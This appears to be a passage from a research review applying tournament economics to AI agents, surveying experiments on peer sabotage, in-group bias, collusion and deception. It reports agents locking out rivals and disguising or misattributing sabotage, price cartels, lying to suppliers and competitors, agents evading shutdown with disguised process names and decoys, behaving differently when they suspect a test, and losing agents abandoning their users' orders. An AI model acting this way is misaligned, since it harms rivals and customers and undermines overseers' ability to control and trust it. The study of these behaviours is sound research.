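Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to in-group bias, a tendency to favour one's own group. This is plausible, but the test removed only the shared goal. Members still read that they belonged to an informal alliance of five researchers, saw a list of their allies' papers and could give those papers the top score. They may have concluded that an alliance is supposed to act together, whatever the stated goal. The option to give allies the top score dishonestly may also have made other dishonest scores seem more acceptable.

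They may also have expected favours in return. Even when told to count only their own papers, members of both models' rings gave allies the top score about 95 percent of the time. That helps a competitor and risks an audit, so it makes sense only if the ally is likely to return the favour. The instructions said that each round had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so allies would usually have had the opportunity.

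### Other evidence of group loyalty

Earlier research had found signs of group bias in language models, though not in decisions to harm anyone. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 56 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and some that had, wrote more positively about their own group and more negatively about others.

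In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues gave agents personal descriptions, then showed each agent two other agents' wrong answers to a question it had already answered correctly. Agents switched more often to the answer from the agent with a similar description. This preference largely disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that even a meaningless group label made models more willing to follow a wrong majority from their own group and less willing to follow one from another group.

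Group labels influence agents much less when favouring their group means giving up points they could keep. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) put agents from 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models into arbitrarily named groups. The agents shared out points for ten rounds, and then each divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Among the OpenAI models that clearly responded to the group name, the name alone typically produced a difference of about 6 points when agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, and about 2 when they could.

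The agents' experience mattered more. Seeing members of their own group favour each other added roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When agents read a history in which their group had favoured outsiders, they did the same. Chen concludes that the agents copied the behaviour they had observed and had no fixed attachment to their group.

Copying can't fully explain the peer-review result, because reviewers saw no record of how their allies had scored papers. The alliance label could have had a strong effect because sabotage carried only a 1 percent risk of an audit. If so, heavier penalties should narrow the gap between ring members and outsiders. Showing members how often their allies sabotage outsiders should widen it.

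Group loyalty also varies between models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly after playing with real groups. When Chen showed them an invented history of groups favouring themselves, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group by more than 5 points, but Opus 5.5 did so by less than 1 point. The behaviour of two Flash models therefore does not reliably predict what other models would do in a ring.

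### Giving up points to hold back a rival

A model may also harm a rival without belonging to a group. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for what it calls envy-like behaviour. Each model chose among four ways of giving points to itself and another model. The researchers then told it whether it was ahead or behind, and by how much, and let it change its choice. They then told it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it change again. This produced 896 conversations for each of three sets of options.

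The weight λ from the executives' contracts helps interpret the choices. Suppose a model maximises its own points minus λ times the other model's points. In one set of options, its best choice would be:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

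Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which gives up one point to lower the other model's score by six. That choice requires only a mild concern for relative results. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes switched to options that punished the other model heavily, even when it lost points itself.

In another set, the options gave a model and its opponent 5 and 7 points, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. The first option left the model two points behind and the others put it two points ahead, though Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe the gap as constant. In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from the first option to the third after an aggressive move by its opponent, giving up four points. It could have had the same lead by choosing the second option and giving up only one, so a desire to be ahead doesn't explain the choice. The model may have been retaliating, or it may have made a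 mistake.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also interpret the results inconsistently in places. Mistral Small, Claude and DeepSeek all regularly chose the second of these options, but they describe Mistral as cooperative and suggest that the other two models' ethical explanations may mask competitiveness.

The models also answered questionnaires about envy and often reported strong reactions to being outperformed. A Gemini model wrote that being surpassed by "a lesser model" was infuriating. But the questions described such feelings, and the researchers acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have. The models' choices are better evidence, although no real opponent lost any points and the models gained nothing by staying ahead.

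### Debates that only one agent survives

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied more openly competitive behaviour in *The Hunger Game Debate*. In their main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the losing agent would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform".

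Another language model graded the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and aggressiveness. The overall score is the average of these four.

| | Finding facts | Research proposals | Persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Overall score, competitive debate | 0.19 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Aggressiveness, ordinary debate | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
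| Aggressiveness, competitive debate | 0.31 | 1.59 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy*, ordinary debate | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy*, competitive debate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

*Share of correct answers for finding facts, and a rating of factual claims for the other two tasks.

Much of the increase in the overall score came from boasting, which isn't sabotage because it doesn't affect a rival's work. Aggressiveness, which included belittling other agents or presenting their ideas as inferior, is closer to sabotage, and it increased most where no answer was clearly correct. But an attack on a rival's proposal may be fair criticism, and it harms the rival's chances only if it influences the judge.

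Agents could harm each other more directly in a version where they voted on the worst proposal and the loser left the debate. The grader found that scapegoating, meaning negative evaluations that agents gave to protect themselves, increased over the rounds. In the essay debates, the scapegoating score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

But the votes themselves seem to have been fairly honest. The agents usually removed Claude Opus 4 first and Grok 4 second, and Ma and colleagues consider this consistent with the models' positions in a public ranking. The theory of promotion contests predicts that an agent that wants to be the sole winner has more reason to remove its strongest rival.

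Feedback from an impartial judge after each round reduced the overall score in all three tasks. In the essay debates, the score fell from 1.18 to 0.71 while factual accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.36. In the fact-finding task, however, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

### How much depends on the prompt

The ordinary and competitive debates differed only in what the agents were told, and nothing actually happened to the losers. The results therefore show how models respond to a prompt that threatens them with removal, but not whether a bonus for ranking first would have the same effect.

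The peer-review prompts were less dramatic, but they stated the payoffs, the chance of an audit and the penalty, and they listed a lower score for a rival's paper as a permitted choice. An agent that had to think of sabotage by itself might do it much less often, so the figure of 12 or 13 percent outside rings is weak evidence of how common sabotage would be elsewhere. The comparison between members and outsiders is stronger, because both groups had the sabotage option and the same audit risk, though it could still depend on how the prompt describes the alliance.

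Small changes in a prompt's wording can strongly affect a model's decisions. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested models in two social dilemmas where the prompt filled in a default choice. The wording of that default affected decisions more than which model was used. In Chen's experiment, rewriting the instructions in plain prose eliminated the effect of past behaviour on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every wording in nine stronger models. Li and colleagues leave tests of other wordings to future work.

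*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour and found that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. This is a serious problem for studies that use models to learn about people. It matters less for studies of how AI agents behave, because companies also write instructions for their agents, and some may tell an agent to beat its competitors.

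The same review found that leading models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65 percent of cases. A model that recognises a classic game may sabotage freely because no real author will lose a paper, or may hold back because the game could be a test of its honesty.

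## Claude agents with conflicting orders, and the same models as sellers

The reviewers in the simulated conference were told that they could mark down a rival, and the debating agents were told that losing meant removal. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents that had ordinary jobs and no reward for outranking each other. Agents with conflicting orders to rewrite the same program attacked each other's work, while agents selling the same product worked together to keep prices up.

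### Three orders for one program

The first experiment used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python. Each agent had orders to migrate this code to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and observed the agents for four hours in each episode.

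Every model in the experiment quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, and their sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some hid what they were doing or made it look like another agent was doing it.

Anthropic grouped the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Others never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

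Chance can't explain such a large difference. But "truce" describes only how an episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions, so the 98 percent figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 agents rarely sabotaged each other. Anthropic notes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

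In many of the truces, agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly," after saying that its peers had not.

### Why the orders created a contest

The agents' orders created a winner-take-all contest, even though nobody told them to beat anyone. Each agent had a job to finish, but only one version of the back end could stay in use. They therefore could not all succeed, unlike workers who earn an absolute reward for reaching a fixed standard. The prize spread was the whole value of completing the task.

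Good work was not enough to win this contest, because an agent could finish a perfect Rust version and another agent could replace it with its own version minutes later.

Suppose each of three agents starts with a one-in-three chance that its version will be left running at the end. If one agent shuts out a rival, its chance rises to one half, but so does the remaining rival's. Half of the benefit goes to an agent that did nothing, which is Konrad's dispersion effect. On a shared machine, an agent could act against both rivals, and shutting both out would raise its chance to 1. That gain of two thirds is four times the one-sixth gain from shutting out one rival, for perhaps twice the work.

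The agents also risked very little by committing sabotage, since they had no job to lose and no colleagues to face. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

Some of the damage was not sabotage in the economic sense. Installing one version displaced another, so the agents could harm each other just by doing their jobs. The victims mistook this for hostility, and some of what they did next was probably retaliation or self-defence.

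An agent that is retaliating should stop once it learns that the others were only following orders, but an agent that wants to win has no such reason to stop, because only one version can survive either way. Many truces came after agents recognised that their orders conflicted, which suggests that mistaken retaliation explains much of the fighting. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

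A truce can also be the better choice for agents trying to complete their orders. If fighting has a 25 percent chance of leaving no working version, each of the three agents has a 25 percent chance of success. If they stop and a human picks one of the three languages, each has a 33 percent chance. But once two agents have stopped, the third could install its own version unopposed. The agents face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two workers, and an agent pursuing only its own order would break the truce. Mythos 5 agents probably also considered other things, such as what the people in charge would want, although the risk of renewed fighting could also have kept them from breaking the truce.

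### Shared access and identical agents

The experiment can't show how often agents end up in such conflicts, because the researchers created one in every episode. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the design, but doesn't report how common that behaviour is.

This experiment is better evidence than the peer-review one that agents will think of sabotage by themselves. Anthropic describes the agents' orders as concerning only the migration, whereas the peer-review prompts listed sabotage as an option.

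The agents also had broad permissions on the shared machine, so they could easily lock each other out. Economists would call this a low cost of sabotage. A company could make sabotage harder by limiting each agent to its own files, or it could give each agent a separate copy of the program and let a human choose between the results. The severity of the sabotage therefore mainly shows what agents do when they have similarly broad permissions on a shared system.

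All of the agents were Claude models, and the three in each episode were identical. Identical agents tend to do the same thing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game chose the same name for their code branch. A Mythos 5 agent that is ready to stop fighting therefore faces two others that are probably ready as well. It might do much worse against two Opus 4.6 agents, or against another company's model. The 98 percent result is for groups of Mythos 5 agents and may not describe how one of them would behave alongside other models.

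### The bake-off

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by holding their own tournament, which one agent called a "bake-off". They compared the application's performance in each language and agreed to keep the winner.

The agent with the Rust order reasoned that Rust would probably win such a comparison. It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up their orders.

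This was much less wasteful than the fighting it replaced, because the agents competed through the quality of their programs. But the contest was now over which measure to use. Rust is known for producing fast programs, so a speed test suits it. A test of how easily the owner's staff could maintain the code might have had a different winner.

Firms do something similar when they press for a product standard that their own products already meet. The Rust agent did not make its rivals' programs worse, so its choice of measure was not sabotage. The agent called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", which seems fair. Performance is a reasonable basis for choosing a language, and the other agents were free to refuse.

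The agents also kept the agreement, although nobody could enforce it. The drawback is that the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under rules that no human had approved. Anthropic counts both a bake-off and a request for human help as truces, but only the request leaves the decision with the people who gave the orders.

### Sellers who avoided a price war

In the pricing game, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on which part of the market each would serve. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

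The researchers then removed every direct means of communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. To show collusion, the prices would also have to stay well above cost, and Anthropic does not report how high they were in this version.

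The game is a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. If it lasts only one round, any price above cost gives a rival a reason to charge a cent less, so the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Repetition changes this. Suppose three sellers pay a wholesale price of 10 and all charge 15, and 24 customers each buy one item per round. The total profit is 120, or 40 per seller. A seller that charges slightly less earns nearly 120 for one round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10.

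Three rounds of cooperation therefore earn as much as one successful undercut, and a seller who expects the game to last longer should keep the price up. With eight sellers, each earns 15 a round, and matching one undercut takes eight rounds of cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agreement is fragile, because a seller loses nothing by undercutting in that round.

An absolute reward favours collusion because a rival's profit doesn't reduce the seller's own reward. If each of three sellers is instead rewarded with its own profit minus half of its rivals' average profit (a λ of one half in the executives' contracts), cooperation is worth only 20 a round, while undercutting is still worth about 120 because the rivals earn nothing. It then takes six rounds of cooperation to match one undercut. If the reward subtracts the rivals' whole average profit, cooperation is worth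 nothing, as it was for the cartel managers, and undercutting always gives the higher reward.

A relative reward should therefore break up the price agreement, which would help customers, but it should also make the sellers more willing to harm each other in other ways. Anthropic gave all of its sellers an absolute goal, so it did not test either prediction.

Comparing the sellers with the migration agents doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. The sellers knew about each other from the start, could all make money at the same time and competed only through their offers to customers. The migration agents differed in all three respects, and any of these differences could explain why they fought while the sellers colluded.

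Identical Claude agents do not always cooperate when it would benefit them. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulated market where agents can do much more than set prices. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and finds suppliers and bargains with them by email. It is told to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on" its bank balance at the end of the year.

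Vending-Bench Arena extends the single-agent version to several agents that run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. The reward is absolute, as in the pricing game, although the company also counts the agent with the most money as the winner. A model that knows this might care about rank too.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a September round in which models from three companies competed in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three.

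| Average final balance | Alone (six runs) | In the Arena (four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition reduced all three balances, as expected when the machines share customers. None of the three models colluded, although an absolute reward makes collusion tempting. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time.

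Earlier Claude models behaved differently. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It still made similar proposals later, including setting minimum prices and dividing up the products.

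These agreements often broke down. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The pricing example predicts this behavior when a seller values the immediate gain from undercutting more than future cooperation. Undercutting hurts the other sellers but gives customers lower prices.

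Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did not play against the same models, which may explain part of the difference between them. But opponents are unlikely to explain all of it, because the change is large and consistent, and an agent can decline every cartel offer no matter who makes it.

### Harm to other sellers

Much of the misconduct in Vending-Bench hurts suppliers and customers. Opus 5.5 falsely claimed that other suppliers had charged it lower prices, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. These acts increase an agent's own profit without harming competitors, except perhaps indirectly.

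In February 2026 Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena and deliberately misdirected its competitors. If a competitor pays more for its stock because of bad advice, the adviser has raised a rival's costs at almost no expense to itself. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were also deceptive. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but it did so less often than these earlier models, was less deceptive, and earned less.

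The behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5 in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. In games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was also the only model to start price collusion.

The wholesale plan is a small version of a supplier raising its rivals' costs. Suppose two machines sell identical cans that both owners can buy for $1. A price war would drive the retail price down to about $1. If one owner becomes the other's only supplier and charges $1.30, the other can't sell for less than $1.30 without losing money. The first owner can then charge just under $1.30 and make almost 30 cents on each can sold from its own machine, plus 30 cents on each can it sells to the rival.

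The plan works only if the competitor depends on Fable 5 for supplies. Agents in the simulation can search for suppliers themselves, so a competitor could end that dependence by finding another wholesaler that sells at $1. Offering to supply a rival can also be ordinary trade that helps both sides. This case differs because Fable 5's stated aim was "locking him into a dependent relationship".

None of this requires a reward for rank, because the agents share a market, like the firms in Salop and Scheffman's model. We therefore learn little from the Arena about how much more harm agents would do if only the winner were rewarded.

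Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), also list lies to competitors and threats of a price war to enforce price-fixing. A price cut can be an attack on a rival, a punishment for breaking an agreement or ordinary competition for customers, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

### When the agent recognises the simulation

Agents may behave differently when they think nobody involved is real. The same slides quote Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If models think this way about competitors too, their behavior in the Arena will overstate how readily they would harm a real competitor.

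Suspicion can also make an agent more cautious. A report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth.

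Fable 5.2 ran its machine alone, so its result is not direct evidence about sabotage. But a model that expects a trap may also refuse a cartel or leave a competitor alone because it thinks someone is checking. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals could reflect a settled objection to price fixing or a guess about what the testers wanted, and the two would lead to different behaviour in a real market.

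## What the evidence predicts for AI agents rewarded by rank

The migration agents and the sellers in the pricing game each had their own goal and were not scored against one another. Many other AI agents receive relative rewards, especially during training. Relative rewards give an agent a motive to sabotage its rivals, but it can do so only if it can affect their results.

### Where AI agents compete for reward

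In competitive self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself. In a zero-sum game such as poker, its whole task is to hurt the opponent within the rules. The role of hurting a rival is less clear-cut in markets. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to trade and set prices against copies of themselves. An agent could hurt its rival by undercutting it, but was rewarded for its own profit.

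Bidding for a contract is a tournament with one prize. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a client's business in each of 50 scenarios. In the simplest version, neither bidder saw the other's proposal, so neither could interfere with it. In a longer version, they could challenge each other's statements in front of the client.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a ranked business simulation. Ten agents posted internet memes to online communities and earned "karma", which represents upvotes. Each agent had access to the others' totals. Agents that chose the same community in the same round earned less, so an agent could hurt a rival by choosing the rival's community, though it usually reduced its own earnings too.

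In other settings agents compete without any contact. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had a simulated audience choose between two messages by the same model, then trained the model on the winning message and discarded the other. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for money, and altered copies of agents chosen from the five most profitable replaced any that went bankrupt. An agent stayed in the market by meeting an absolute standard, solvency, but it could be copied only if its profit ranked in the top five.

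Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of training language models, also uses relative scoring. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others.

### An illustration of group-relative scoring

*ThreadWeaver* (2025) gives the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

*score = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation*

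Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success scores 1 and each failure scores −1. If one successful attempt had spoiled the other, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The remaining success would score about 1.73, and the spoiled attempt would drop from 1 to −0.58. The two original failures would rise from −1 to −0.58 although neither took part in the sabotage, which is Konrad's dispersion effect.

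The gain shrinks quickly in larger groups. The table assumes that half of the attempts succeed and that one success then spoils another.

| Attempts in the group | Score of a success | Score after spoiling another success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.13 |

This matters only if the attempts share an environment, and normally they don't. In *GR2PO* (2026), which applies group-relative training to robots, the simulated environments run independently. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a design in which all attempts in a group face the same random faults, such as failed tool calls. This removes shared luck from the comparison, as ranking workers does for an employer. But each attempt still has its own history, so sharing faults doesn't mean the attempts share a machine.

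Some training uses shared environments. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trained simulated robots to retreat when the ground collapses. When two environments shared a piece of terrain, collapses caused interference in about 28 percent of the training episodes that got as far as the opening. When 32 or more shared it, the figure was over 90 percent. The interference was accidental and worsened what the robots learned.

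Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a closer case. In a slightly faulty setup, many Mythos 5 agents shut down other agents that shared their resources. They also tried to avoid being shut down, for example by disguising their process names or launching decoys. Some wrongly believed that a keyword filter was stopping them. Scarce resources and self-defence could explain this behaviour without any relative score. No published case seems to show a model learning to spoil other attempts in its own training group.

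A model would also have to try sabotage before training could reward it. Tran and Yu's models learned only strategies that they readily tried. A price war would have deterred a rival that kept undercutting them and would have been profitable, but the models rarely tried one, so none learned to wage one. When the researchers forced price wars into training, the models did learn them, though in three of four runs only for situations like the forced ones. Sabotage that requires several steps that lower a model's reward may therefore never develop, while a model could by chance try a single command that sacrifices little reward. A more capable model that already knows how to shut down another process might try it sooner.

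### Harm to customers and the public

Agents that can't sabotage their rivals can still compete in ways that hurt other people. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
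|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. Some of the relative increases were large, but most messages still contained none of the false claims in the table. Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen's misleading sales claims increased by more than half, but its pitches sold hardly any better. Llama's sales improved much more, with almost no increase in deception.

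A false sales pitch is closer to doping than to sabotage, because it makes the seller look better without changing the rival's message. It doesn't require a reward for rank, since a seller paid a fixed commission would have the same reason to exaggerate. El and Zou always trained on the winner of a pair, so their results can't separate the effect of comparison from the effect of having to please an audience.

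In Ying and colleagues' study, each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and could lie about them. After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood from 64 to 78 percent. Nobody had told it that it could deceive.

More lying probably accounts for only part of this improvement. Even before the review, the six models lied in 84 to 94 percent of sessions when their instructions didn't mention deception. The review also showed them their opponent's bid, from which they could have learned to write a better proposal.

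Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could win too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session for Gemini, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. The paper defines this count as the number of deceptive claims but interprets it as rhetorical effort. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a truthful bidder can compete.

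Deception was less successful in *MemeEconomy*, which tested whether agents would post harmful memes, such as ones that mock a disability or advocate violence.

| Final place | Agent | Karma | Harmful memes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
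| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The three least harmful agents took the top three places. Sakib and colleagues estimate that nine of the ten agents would have earned more by replacing their harmful memes with good ones.

The rules of the simulation make this result less surprising. Harmful memes could earn the most karma in 70 percent of the events, but moderators removed 30 percent of harmful memes, which earned less on average than good memes in every event. The leading agents also ran on some of the most capable models, and those models may have made better choices in other ways. The tournament shows that harmless agents can win when the rules make harm less rewarding on average, but El and Zou's simulated customers had no such rules.

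### Larger prizes and easier access

The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that current evaluations don't measure how AI agents tend to behave in groups. The predictions drawn from human contests therefore remain mostly untested.

Sabotage should increase with the prize spread, as it does in laboratory tournaments. But an AI agent has no salary or career, so a prize affects it only through its instructions or its training. The standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0. Lazear's remedy of narrowing the spread would therefore have no effect. It could work in versions like Tran and Yu's, which subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

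No AI experiment seems to have varied the prize spread and measured sabotage. In the peer-review simulation, only one of the two language models sabotaged more when the stakes were raised by making future submissions depend on scores. Sakib and colleagues tested a different kind of stake by running agents one at a time and telling some that they had to reach a financial target to continue. All ten models then chose more harmful memes, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute this mainly to the threat of elimination rather than the size of the reward. If sabotage works the same way, a small bonus for the winner may be less dangerous than a rule that shuts down the loser.

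Sabotage should also increase when agents have easier access to their rivals. It can take an AI agent very little effort, since one command may be enough to lock a rival out. The migration agents all had the same broad permissions, so testing this would mean giving some agents access to the shared machine and others access only to their own files, with the same orders for both groups.

In an episode from *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sabotaged a rival when it didn't need to. The players were collecting apples, and one agent could "zap" another to disable it temporarily. The agent zapped a rival and took an apple. When a new apple appeared, the agent was nearer to it than the rival was and could have taken it, but it waited for the rival to come closer and zapped the rival again. One episode can't show how often agents do this.

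Agents can also harm everyone at once by overloading a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted only 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so this was not necessarily sabotage. But copies of one model tend to choose the same tactic at the same time, so even mild competition between them can become very destructive.

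### Detection, numbers and leaders

A higher risk of detection should reduce sabotage, but the penalties that deter people may have little effect on an AI agent. Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Developers can instead penalise an agent during training, which changes the model and so affects every later copy. But this training may also reward copies that hide their sabotage better.

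No experiment with language models seems to have tested whether a higher risk of being caught reduces sabotage of rivals. The peer-review simulation kept the audit rate at 1 percent. In *MemeEconomy*, agents chose harmful memes 63.3 percent of the time after moderators had removed a post, compared with 34.5 percent after a round without a removal. Some gap would appear even if removals didn't change behavior, because agents that post more harmful memes tend to have more posts removed. But the published rates imply that if each agent had kept to its own average, the gap would have been smaller, with about 50 percent after a removal and 45 percent otherwise. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal did not deter the agents, but their comparison doesn't show whether a heavier or more certain penalty would have.

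Sabotage aimed at one victim should become less common as the number of rivals grows. This prediction is untested for language models, because Li and colleagues kept the number of agents fixed in their conferences, as Anthropic did in the migration experiment. It may fail where one command can sabotage every rival at once.

The prediction of sabotage may also fail among copies of one model if they value each other's success, as members of a reviewing ring do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack instead of obstructing one another. Such cooperation protects the copies but may put outsiders at greater risk.

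In a contest for one prize, contestants can be expected to sabotage the leader. Group-relative scoring has a similar effect, because an agent gains nothing by spoiling an attempt that has already failed. But copies of one model have similar abilities, so there may be no obvious leader. The debating agents usually voted out weaker models first, but they may have been judging the proposals honestly. *MemeEconomy* found that agents above and below the median rank made harmful choices at almost the same rate (37.2 and 37.8 percent), but those choices were not directed at rivals.

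Training may also have given models norms that weaken all these effects. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for a shared resource. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round competed as standard theory predicts. Agents given a prompt about repeated play and the benefits of cooperation lowered their bids together and reached the best joint result.

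Yao and colleagues describe the agents as putting a positive weight on others' payoffs, unlike an executive whose pay falls when rivals do well. That weight dropped almost to zero as soon as an opponent stopped cooperating. The prompt had explained why lower bids would help everyone and advised agents to punish exploitation. Some of the cooperation therefore came from the instructions, and an instruction to finish first might end that cooperation.

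These predictions are easier to test on AI agents than on people, because nobody can run the same employee through the same promotion contest twice. Tran and Yu copied a running market with its agents and future random draws, changed one agent's action in one copy, and compared what happened next. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of raising the prize, adding a rival or announcing an audit halfway through a contest.

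### Remedies and their costs

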